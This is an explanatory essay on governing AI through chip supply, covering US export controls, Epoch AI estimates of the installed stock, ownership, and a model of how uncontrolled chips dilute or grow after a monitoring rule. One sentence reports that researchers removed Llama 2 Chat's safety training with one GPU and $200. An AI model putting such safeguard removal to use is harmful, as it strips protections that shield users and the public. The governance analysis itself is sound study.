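# Installed AI hardware and the durability of compute control

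## What controlling the supply of AI chips means

Supply-side control is the attempt to govern AI by restricting or tracking the production, sale and movement of the chips it runs on. The best-known example is the set of export controls the United States introduced on October 7, 2022, which banned sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organizations and strictly limited exports of the machinery for making them. The United States has revised the rules since, most recently in November 2026.

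Rules of this kind have the most effect on chips that have not yet been sold. But chip companies have already delivered the equivalent of more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Some of that hardware is abroad, some is in private hands, and some is offered for resale. Control over new chips may therefore become less effective as the number of chips already sold grows.

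### What the chips do

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most AI calculations can run at the same time, according to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a set of AI forecasts. Accelerators therefore do far better than an ordinary computer's central processor, because they carry out thousands of calculations at once. Many accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers designed to draw images and AI researchers began using around 2010–2012. Google makes its own accelerator, the TPU.

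AI chips are used for training and inference. Training produces a model. The software starts with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It makes predictions on a batch of text or images, measures how far off they were, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this many times. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

Training takes many chips because a few would take too long. The amount of calculation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, used an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. An H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second, and they assumed that a real training run gets 30 percent of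 that. At that rate, one H100 would need a little over 2,100 years. Ten thousand would need about eleven weeks and would cost roughly $100 million at the rental prices of the time.

The chips also have to exchange data constantly. Each chip usually works on its own slice of the training data and calculates how it would change the model's weights. The chips must then pool their changes before the next step can begin. The largest models do not fit into one chip's memory, so engineers spread a single model over several chips, which pass intermediate results back and forth. The links that carry this traffic are called the interconnect, and when they are slow, expensive chips sit idle. A cluster is a group of chips that works as a single system. Its parts could be in different cities, but operators generally put them in one data center because communication takes longer over greater distances.

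Running one copy of a trained model, known as inference, takes far fewer chips than training it. The weights no longer change and each user's question can be handled independently, so a copy needs only enough chips to hold the model and answer at a tolerable speed. Sastry and colleagues put that at "perhaps only a few dozen chips". Most AI computing still goes to inference because popular services run a great many copies (Amazon's cloud business put the share at 90 percent). Somebody who has stolen a model, or downloaded a free one, and wants to run it privately needs far fewer chips than such a service.

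### Counting computing power

AI chips differ a good deal in speed, so they are commonly counted in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. AI developers now widely use 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

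Epoch AI itself describes this as an imperfect proxy because it relies on paper specifications. Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves, the 30 percent in the GPT-4 example, and it depends on memory, software and especially the interconnect. Ten thousand H100-equivalents in one well-built cluster count the same in the statistics as ten thousand scattered over a hundred warehouses, although the single cluster is far more useful for training a large model.

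It also matters whether a figure refers to the stock, meaning all chips in existence, or the flow, meaning the chips made in a given period. A licensing rule acts on the flow. It can change deliveries as soon as next month, but it doesn't by itself affect chips delivered last year.

### Licensing a concentrated industry

Data, algorithms and finished models are harder for governments to control than chips because they are easy to copy, and a copy is very hard to recall once it is released. A chip is a physical object, and while one customer is using its computing power, another cannot. Large collections of chips are also easy to notice. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

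Very few companies design and manufacture advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues found that in early 2024, TSMC of Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones. TSMC depended on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs, but its share is smaller when the count includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI data, attributes more than 60 percent of all AI computing power to Nvidia. Five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's capacity.

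Data-center AI chips are also easy to single out. Sastry and colleagues estimated that they made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They can therefore be regulated without affecting phones, laptops and nearly all other computing.

A government with authority over a company that supplies AI chips can require a licence for each sale, and then grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. The United States does all three. Exporters need a licence to ship covered chips to about 45 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a legal briefing on the November 2026 rule. They also need one to supply any company headquartered in China or certain other countries, wherever the company takes delivery. Officials start from a presumption of approval for most shipments to the United Arab Emirates. Washington bars Nvidia's Blackwell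 chips from China, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Chinese customers may buy the older H200 under conditions that include a 25 percent tariff, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

Control over AI chips belongs to particular governments. Beijing can control a Huawei processor in a Shenzhen data center, but Washington cannot. A claim that a chip is "uncontrolled" therefore needs to specify which government lacks control over it.

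### Three things that control can mean

People use "control" of AI chips to mean at least three different abilities: denying someone a chip, knowing where the chip is, and knowing what its users do with it.

A government can deny access to chips most effectively before they are sold. Whoever holds a chip can keep everyone else from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. Until delivery, the holder is a company that has to answer to a licensing office. After delivery, it is the customer, and a government that changes its mind needs legal or physical power over that customer. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy and one of the main contributors to the 2024 paper, contrasted this with rented computing. He said a cloud provider can cut off a worrying customer at any moment, but that he has "a way harder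 time" once a chip has left the country.

A Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sold computing power to Chinese firms from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The November 2026 rule aims to close this gap by requiring a supplier to get a licence for chips that it knows will go to a data center serving companies from China and other restricted countries on a significant scale. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a conversion that puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Chips have also entered China illegally despite the controls. Epoch AI's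 *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025.

A sales record shows only where a chip was delivered, not where it is now. In 2023 Wiblin and Harris described AI chips as readily available and untracked. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require manufacturers to track them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one candidate method, which combines a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity with a measurement of signal delay. Even if this method works perfectly, it does not limit what the owner can train on the chip.

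What users do with a chip is the hardest thing to learn, even in the United States, where the locations and owners of the big data centers are well known. Virtually all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity belongs to their cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so knowing who owns a chip doesn't reliably show who uses it. Cloud companies also sell their services partly on the promise not to look at what customers do. Heim gave the example of Netflix, which runs on Amazon's machines even though Amazon has a competing video service. The provider does know how many chips a customer used and for how many hours, because it bills for them.

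Chip use and network traffic can help show whether a customer is training a large model, but not what the model is for. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and their peak speed gives an upper limit on the FLOP a customer can have used, and a low enough limit rules out a large training run. A cluster that serves users needs a constant internet connection, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored on site.

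In practice, an authority can have some of these abilities over a chip and lack others. If a Chinese company buys an H200 under licence, the US government knows the buyer and probably the chip's first address. But it has no dependable way of taking the chip back, and the Institute for Security and Technology doubts that American officials can credibly audit the licence conditions once the chip and its user are in China. A rented chip in Malaysia may have a known location and an owner nobody objects to, yet be used by a customer who could not have bought it. Strictly speaking, the uncontrolled stock consists of working chips that the authority cannot deny, locate or monitor. Many chips escape one or two kinds of control but not the rest, so any count has to state which kind it is about.

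### The 2024 statement of the problem

Sastry and colleagues broadly favoured governing AI through computing power, with many reservations. The nineteen authors included several from OpenAI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their own summary of the paper, that this was a fair ground for suspicion. The paper also gave the clearest early account of why the approach might become less effective over time, which eases that suspicion somewhat.

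They argued that controls on chips work better when a given level of ability takes a lot of computation, when computation is expensive, and when the work has to happen in a large data center. They saw all three conditions weakening. Researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same performance with fewer operations. The computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two to two and a half years. And training methods that need less communication could let a developer split one run among several smaller sites, which are harder to detect. They concluded that each year developers could reach a given performance "using less, cheaper, and more decentralized compute, and consequently somewhat less governable".

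They qualified the claim with "somewhat" and added that nobody knew whether the trends would last. They also thought the damage to compute control would depend on whether a government wants to stay ahead of rivals or to keep one particular capability out of reach. Wiblin and Harris were more direct about the timing, suggesting that within a decade or two a home computer might be able to do training that once took a specialized supercomputer.

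Even if smuggling and resale stopped tomorrow, the chips already out of reach of controls would become more useful each year, because better algorithms run on old hardware too. Smuggling, resale and foreign production add more chips to that stock, and better algorithms make those chips more useful as well. Sastry and colleagues dealt with this kind of evasion under a separate heading.

The amount of hardware outside control is a poor guide to what its holders can do with it, because AI projects differ widely in how much computing they need. Training GPT-4 took the equivalent of 10,000 H100s for eleven weeks. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations, which a hundred H100s could do in less than six weeks at the same assumed speed. Researchers cited by Sastry and colleagues used one GPU and $200 to strip the safety training out of Llama 2 Chat,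 a model that Meta had released for anyone to download.

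## How many AI chips exist and who holds them

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The total has to be estimated because most of these companies don't publish how many chips they sell. Other organizations that discuss the world's AI hardware, including the Federal Reserve (2026), often use Epoch AI's data, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

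The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates Epoch AI's first count, of more than 15 million H100 equivalents, to January 8, 2026. The difference between that count and the later one is probably mostly one quarter of sales. Epoch AI now puts the total for the end of September 2025 at about 16 million, which suggests that the January count stopped around then.

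### How Epoch AI makes the count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from the revenue the company reports each quarter for data-center computing products. It splits that revenue among chip models using executives' comments to investors, divides each model's revenue by an estimated price, and converts the resulting chip counts to H100-equivalents.

Nvidia has published just enough sales data to check Epoch AI's model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported sales outside China through October 2025 of 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.5 million Blackwell chips.

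Estimates for the other companies involve more guesswork. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, which had about $20 billion in AI chip revenue in 2025. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of that to TPUs, then divides it by an estimated price per chip based on manufacturing costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin. It estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for a TPUv7 and about $4,100 for a v6e, so the chip count depends heavily on which model Broadcom was shipping at the time. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions in January 2026, its estimate of the computing power of all TPUs rose by 36 percent, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5 percent, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

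Epoch AI had inferred from data-center construction that Amazon had about 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, whose estimates of 2025 production range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI prefers the higher figure because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail and the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

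In most of the 90 percent intervals for individual chips, the top is about twice the bottom. The world total is probably more reliable because it depends mainly on the Nvidia figures, which have the best evidence.

### How fast the stock is growing

*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* gives a growth rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that Epoch AI fitted the trend to the computing power sold each quarter, so the rate describes growth in sales rather than in the total stock.

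Sales growth has also slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly sales of AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means they double every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

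The stock of AI chips roughly tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were added that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, the total will pass 50 million by the end of that year. This is an extrapolation, but the quarterly figures are consistent with rapid growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of everything sold through 2025.

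Peak arithmetic speed may understate how fast capacity has grown. Epoch AI also has an index of how well chips run finished models, which accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Chips sold and chips running

A chip that Nvidia has sold may not be installed yet. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that builds servers and ships them to someone else. The final owner then has to install them. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though it had cut this to weeks by late 2025.

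Nobody knows the average delay between a chip's sale and its first use, so Epoch AI considers two cases. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. If it is two quarters, the figure falls to about 12 million. The gap is this wide only because sales are growing so quickly.

The number of chips in operation better indicates what AI companies could do at that moment. The larger figure matters more for control over supply, because it includes chips that their makers no longer hold but that are still waiting to be installed.

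### Owners, users and host countries

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest "hyperscalers" (companies that run enormous data centers), own most of the world's AI computing power. Their combined share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google alone owns about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* finds that around three quarters of Google's computing power comes from its own TPUs.

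All five are American companies, so on this measure US control has been getting stronger. But the amount of hardware held by everyone else also more than doubled in 2025. The remaining 29 percent came to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. A year earlier the whole world had fewer than 7 million, and if the five held at least 63 percent of those, everyone else had at most 2.5 million. Many of these other owners, such as CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI, are also American and within easy reach of US law, so the 29 percent includes hardware that the US can control.

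Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the developers themselves had available in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
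| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. That is 38 percent of the chips in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about half if it takes two quarters. Epoch AI judges that the five probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller AI developers, to freely downloadable models, and to uses such as choosing what appears in an Instagram feed.

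That share may not stay low, because OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. As an illustration, Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start from 20 percent of the world's computing power and keep growing a third faster than the total, they would use about 80 percent within five years. The two companies could hardly sustain that growth once they were buying most of the chips produced.

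Using customs records and production data, Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, and roughly 18 percent in all other countries combined. The American share was between 60 and 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. China's share was larger by number of chips, at 18 percent, because its chips were less powerful on average.

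Each of these measures relates to a different kind of control. A government can deny access to chips only if it can give their owner orders. The host country can send inspectors into the building or seize the chips inside. The user decides what the chips are used for and may have no legal connection with either government. When xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, control over the chips' use passed to Anthropic, although no chips were moved or sold.

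Country figures can mislead when computing power is rented across borders. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of the computing power available to China in November 2026 was in rented data centers abroad. Counting chips by location assigns that hardware to the host countries, while counting by owner assigns it to the cloud companies.

### Chip generations and cluster sizes

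Because sales have grown so quickly, the stock is young. Epoch AI's estimates for some of the main types are as follows:

| Chip | Maker | Estimated number sold | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 4.3 million | Through October 2025 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Nvidia | 1.6 million | Through October 2025 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | Nvidia | 0.9 million | Through October 2025 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 1.4 million | Through early 2026 |
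| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.6 million | 2024–2025 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.65 million | 2024–2025 |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon (China) | 0.14 million | 2024–2025 |

These chips differ widely in computing power. Epoch AI counts an Ascend 910B as about a third of an H100 and a Siyuan 590 as about a quarter. The B300 began shipping in mid-2025, yet by the January 2026 count it made up most of the computing power Nvidia was selling.

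Six-year-old AI chips are still normal research tools. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts which chips researchers name in their papers. It projects 15,327 mentions in 2026 for Nvidia's A100, which first shipped in 2020, and 9,823 for the newer H100 and H200 together. Papers lag behind purchases, and the leading companies publish little, so these counts reflect chip use at universities better than at companies like OpenAI.

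Much less is known about how the chips are grouped into clusters. Air Street Press tracks clusters whose owners or locations are public, and by July 2026 it had found about 461,000 Hopper chips in operation, or about 11 percent of the Hoppers that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold. It had found an even smaller share of Blackwell chips, with about 120,000 in operation compared with 2.5 million sold by the previous October. Epoch AI's own cluster database covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI*.

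A few sites hold most of the visible chips. Colossus 1 has 200,000 of the 461,000 Hoppers, and the six largest clusters together have nearly nine tenths. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from about 80,000 H100-equivalents to 300,000 by June 2025. China's biggest sites seem to be well behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

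The geographic split among known clusters is close to the one from customs records. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* finds that, among the 482 clusters in Epoch AI's database with a confirmed location and known performance, 77.6 percent of computing power is in the United States and 10.8 percent is in China. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the Federal Reserve warns that the Chinese cluster figures are lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

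Large clusters are also much easier to find than small ones, so the named sites are a poor guide to installations of a few hundred or a few thousand chips. The November 2026 US rule on remote access begins to apply at that size.

### What the counts leave out

Epoch AI counts dedicated data-center chips. It leaves out consumer graphics cards and several smaller lines of AI chips, including those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. It believes these smaller lines add up to less than 10 percent of world capacity. Its records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other companies, so earlier purchases are missing. It also doesn't subtract broken or retired chips, which makes the count too high. Neither the missing purchases nor the dead chips change the total much, because there are far fewer old chips than new ones.

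The world total already includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them before they were smuggled, but ownership and import records can place them with the wrong company or in the wrong country. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world stock. Epoch AI did not add smuggled Nvidia chips to its ownership dataset until April 30, 2026, according to the dataset's changelog.

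Two weeks before that, Epoch AI had corrected an error that counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The error had added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the category for unnamed owners, more than the median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China. Anyone who estimated the uncontrolled stock by subtracting known holdings from the world total could easily have mistaken the double-counted chips for missing hardware.

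## How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Suppose a government requires every new AI chip to contain hardware that lets inspectors check what its owner has used it for. On the day the rule takes effect, no chip already in use has that hardware, so inspectors can't monitor any of the world's computing power. The government could find and modify the old chips, which would be slow and difficult, or it could wait. The stock of AI chips has grown so fast that within a few years the old ones would make up a small part of it, even if they all still worked.

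### The dilution formula

Let G be the factor by which the stock grows in a year. If the stock is S when the control begins, it is S × G^t after t years. The old chips still amount to S, so their share of the total is 1/G^t.

Epoch AI puts G at about 3.3 since 2022. At that rate the old chips make up 30 percent of the total after one year, 9 percent after two and 3 percent after three. (The figure is for sales, but the stock grows at nearly the same rate once sales have grown steadily for a few years.)

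The sales records give a rough check. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2022 and 2023, and comparing them with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, gives the following:

| Chips sold by the end of | H100-equivalents | Actual share of the end-2025 total | Share by the formula, G = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 6.7 million | 33% | 30% |
| 2023 | about 1.6 million | 8% | 9% |
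| 2022 | about 0.3 million | 1.4% | 3% |

The 2022 figure is too low because the early records are incomplete. Even if the true number is twice as high, the hardware that existed when the United States introduced its first chip controls in October 2022 made up only about 3 percent of the total by the end of 2025.

These are shares of computing power. Old chips' share of the total number of chips falls more slowly, because each new chip has more computing power than an old one. According to Epoch AI, the number of Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled.

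### Adding leakage

Some new chips will escape the control too. Let ℓ be the leak rate, the fraction of newly made computing capacity that ends up uncontrolled, and let u0 be the uncontrolled share on the day the control begins. After t years the uncontrolled stock has two parts. The old uncontrolled chips still amount to u0 × S. The leaked chips amount to ℓ times everything made since, which is S × G^t − S. Dividing the sum by the total stock gives the uncontrolled share:

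u(t) = ℓ + (u0 − ℓ) · G^(−t)

The gap between the uncontrolled share and the leak rate shrinks by a factor of G every year. In the long run, that share settles at the leak rate, almost regardless of where it started.

For the monitoring rule, u0 is 1, because inspectors can monitor none of the existing chips. Take a leak rate of 5 percent, purely as an illustration. With the starting stock counted as 1, the next four years look like this:

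| Years after the start | Total stock | Old chips | Leaked new chips | All uncontrolled chips | Uncontrolled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.3 | 1 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 34% |
| 2 | 10.9 | 1 | 0.49 | 1.49 | 14% |
| 3 | 35.9 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 7.6% |
| 4 | 118.6 | 1 | 5.88 | 6.88 | 5.8% |

After three years, the uncontrolled share has fallen to 7.6 percent, but the amount of computing power that inspectors can't monitor has grown to 2.75 times what it was at the start. Both figures come from the same row of the table, and much of the disagreement about old chips is over which one to use.

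The old chips are the main problem for only about two and a half years. After that, leaked new chips, which are also better, provide more than half of the uncontrolled computing power. Each additional percentage point of leakage adds computing power equal to about a third of the starting stock by the end of the third year.

The share of chips outside a government's control can also rise. If it starts at 1 percent and 5 percent of new chips leak, it reaches 4.9 percent within three years. Fast growth in the stock speeds up this rise, because the old chips are soon outnumbered by new ones, a larger share of which is uncontrolled.

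### Slower growth and failing chips

A growth factor of 3.3 may be too high for the coming years, since Epoch AI's figure for sales since 2024 is only about 2.5. The next table repeats the worked example, again with a 5 percent leak rate, for several growth factors:

| Yearly growth factor | Old chips' share after three years | Uncontrolled share after three years | Uncontrolled amount, as a multiple of the starting stock |
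|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 3% | 7.6% | 2.75 |
| 2.5 | 6% | 11% | 1.73 |
| 2.0 | 12.5% | 17% | 1.35 |
| 1.3 | 46% | 48% | 1.06 |

Slower growth in the chip industry leaves a larger share of hardware uncontrolled, but a smaller total amount. Whether faster growth is preferable therefore depends on which of the two matters more.

The argument doesn't require constant growth. The factor G^(−t) is the starting stock divided by the stock at time t, and that ratio can be calculated from any forecast of the stock. Growth could plausibly slow because of spending. Epoch AI warns that rapid growth in AI investment may not continue after 2026, but also notes that the stock could keep growing for years if spending stayed flat, and that chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year.

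Suppose sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, bringing the total to about 53 million H100-equivalents, and spending is flat from then on. Each year's additions would be only 1.3 times the previous year's. Chips sold by the end of 2026 would still make up 55 percent of the stock after one year, 35 percent after two and 24 percent after three. A government that began its control at the end of 2026 and relied on the original calculation's figure of 3 percent after three years would underestimate the older chips' share by a factor of about eight.

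Chip failures lower the uncontrolled share, though they matter much less while growth is fast. Suppose a fraction d of all chips, controlled and uncontrolled alike, fails each year, and G describes the growth of the working stock. The factor G^(−t) becomes ((1 − d)/G)^t. Again only as an illustration, if 10 percent of chips fail each year, the uncontrolled share after three years is 6.9 percent rather than 7.6, and the uncontrolled amount is 2.5 times the starting stock rather than 2.75.

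The reason is easier to see with continuous rates, which can be added together. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), an engineering study of data centers in space, discounts installed chips by adding the rate at which they fail permanently to the rate at which newer ones surpass them. Growth by a factor of 3.3 a year is a continuous rate of about 1.19, and losing 10 percent of chips a year is a rate of about 0.11, so growth contributes roughly eleven times as much as chip losses to the decline in the old chips' share.

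### The case for controlling only new chips

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants new AI chips to support attestation, meaning that a chip can prove to an outsider what it is running. He accepts that older chips would keep working for years, leaving a significant fraction of the world's computing power outside the scheme. He calls this a genuine limitation, "but not a fatal one". He argues that governance "must govern the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem" and that the ungoverned fraction will fall as new chips spread.

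The table supports his claim about the fraction, as long as growth stays high and few new chips leak. Applying a rule at a handful of factories would also be much easier than looking for millions of chips held by thousands of owners. The rule does a lot of good even by the least favorable measure, the size of the unmonitored stock. After three years, the unmonitored stock would be 2.75 times the size of the starting stock, compared with 35.9 times without the rule, when every chip would be unmonitored.

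Gomes compares the transition with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and with the end of leaded petrol. Both allowed old products to remain in use for years while new ones had to meet a stricter standard. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of the chemicals released, and an old refrigerator releases just as much after other people buy better ones. Waiting worked because the old equipment eventually wore out. If the danger from AI chips also depends on their total number, it will last as long as the old chips do, even as their share shrinks.

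### Proportion or absolute number

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips keep a record of the models their owners train on them, so that inspectors could detect large training runs that break an agreed rule. He noted that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, and that governments might be unable to modify or even find many of them. He expected these older chips to matter less as newer chips improved. But he also pointed out that inspectors can't guarantee they would detect a training run of a given size if somebody could carry out a run that large entirely on unmonitored chips.

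That limit depends on how many unmonitored chips one developer can gather, not on the world's total. In the worked example, the limit could rise by a factor of 2.75 over three years while the uncontrolled share fell by more than 90%. Shavit's partial answer was that the most advanced training runs would probably still need large numbers of chips that inspectors could monitor. He thought these were the runs society would most need time to adapt to.

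Shavit's prediction about dilution has held up. The chips in Epoch AI's records up to the time he wrote come to about 0.4 million H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of the total at the end of 2025. But uncontrolled chips are diluted only once new chips are controlled. In 2025, two years after Shavit's paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, knew of no recent significant progress toward building governance mechanisms into chips. A scheme that began at the end of 2025 would have had to leave out or track down about fifty times as much old hardware as one that began in early 2023. The uncontrolled share would have started at 100 percent in either case, so a calculation based on shares does not show this difference.

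In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. They answer the objection that tracking down existing chips is pointless because new ones will soon far outnumber them, arguing that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion".

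They are clearly right about a treaty of this kind. By their figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP. One ten-thousandth of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 is 2,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach it in about six days. A treaty that brought 99.99 percent of the world's chips under monitoring could therefore still fail. The hidden developer would be unaffected if the rest of the world bought a hundred times as many chips the following year.

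Better algorithms make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The smallest cluster that inspectors have to worry about would shrink at the same rate, going from 16 H100s to less than one H100 after three years. Their proposed treaty would also restrict AI research, partly for this reason.

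An absolute count can also mislead, since 20 million unmonitored chips spread among thousands of owners are not equivalent to a single cluster of that size. Five American companies own most of the world's stock, and their data centers are easy to find. That should reassure the US government, which can give those companies orders. But China, as a party to the treaty, would suspect that some of the companies' chips were being used for a secret American project, and Scher and colleagues expect the US to suspect China of running a secret project too.

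The benefit of finding old chips depends heavily on the leak rate. If a government brought every old chip under control on the first day of the worked example, the uncontrolled computing power after three years would be 1.75 times the starting stock rather than 2.75 times. After four years, the search would have reduced the uncontrolled amount by only 15 percent, because most of it would come from leaked chips. With a leak rate of 0.1 percent, the search would reduce the uncontrolled amount after three years by 97 percent. The search is therefore most useful to a government that has already stopped nearly all the leaks. Scher and colleagues propose both finding old chips and preventing leaks, with inspectors following each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center.

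The uncontrolled amount could shrink by itself if uncontrolled chips failed faster than new ones leaked. With a growth factor of 3.3 and 10 percent of chips failing each year, a year's production is 2.4 times the stock at the start of that year. When all existing chips are uncontrolled, the leak rate therefore has to be below about 4 percent for the uncontrolled amount to shrink. Once the uncontrolled share falls to 5 percent, the leak rate has to be below about 0.2 percent, because far fewer uncontrolled chips are left to fail.

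### If chip production stops

Dilution requires new chips, so it stops when production stops. G is then 1, so G^(−t) also stays at 1 and the uncontrolled share remains constant for as long as the halt lasts. Chip failures don't change that share if controlled and uncontrolled chips fail at the same rate.

A later halt to production therefore leaves a smaller share of the world's chips unmonitored, but a larger total amount. If production stops on the day the monitoring rule takes effect, inspectors can monitor none of the world's chips, and waiting will never improve that. If it stops a year later, 34 percent of the stock remains unmonitored, and after three years 7.6 percent. The unmonitored amount, however, grows to 1.12 times the starting stock after one year and 2.75 times after three.

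The uncontrolled share can also grow during a halt. The formula counts only leaks of new chips, but owners can sell or hide previously controlled chips, and no new supply offsets those losses. If 1 percent of the controlled chips went missing each year, an uncontrolled share of 7.6 percent would grow to about 12 percent in five years.

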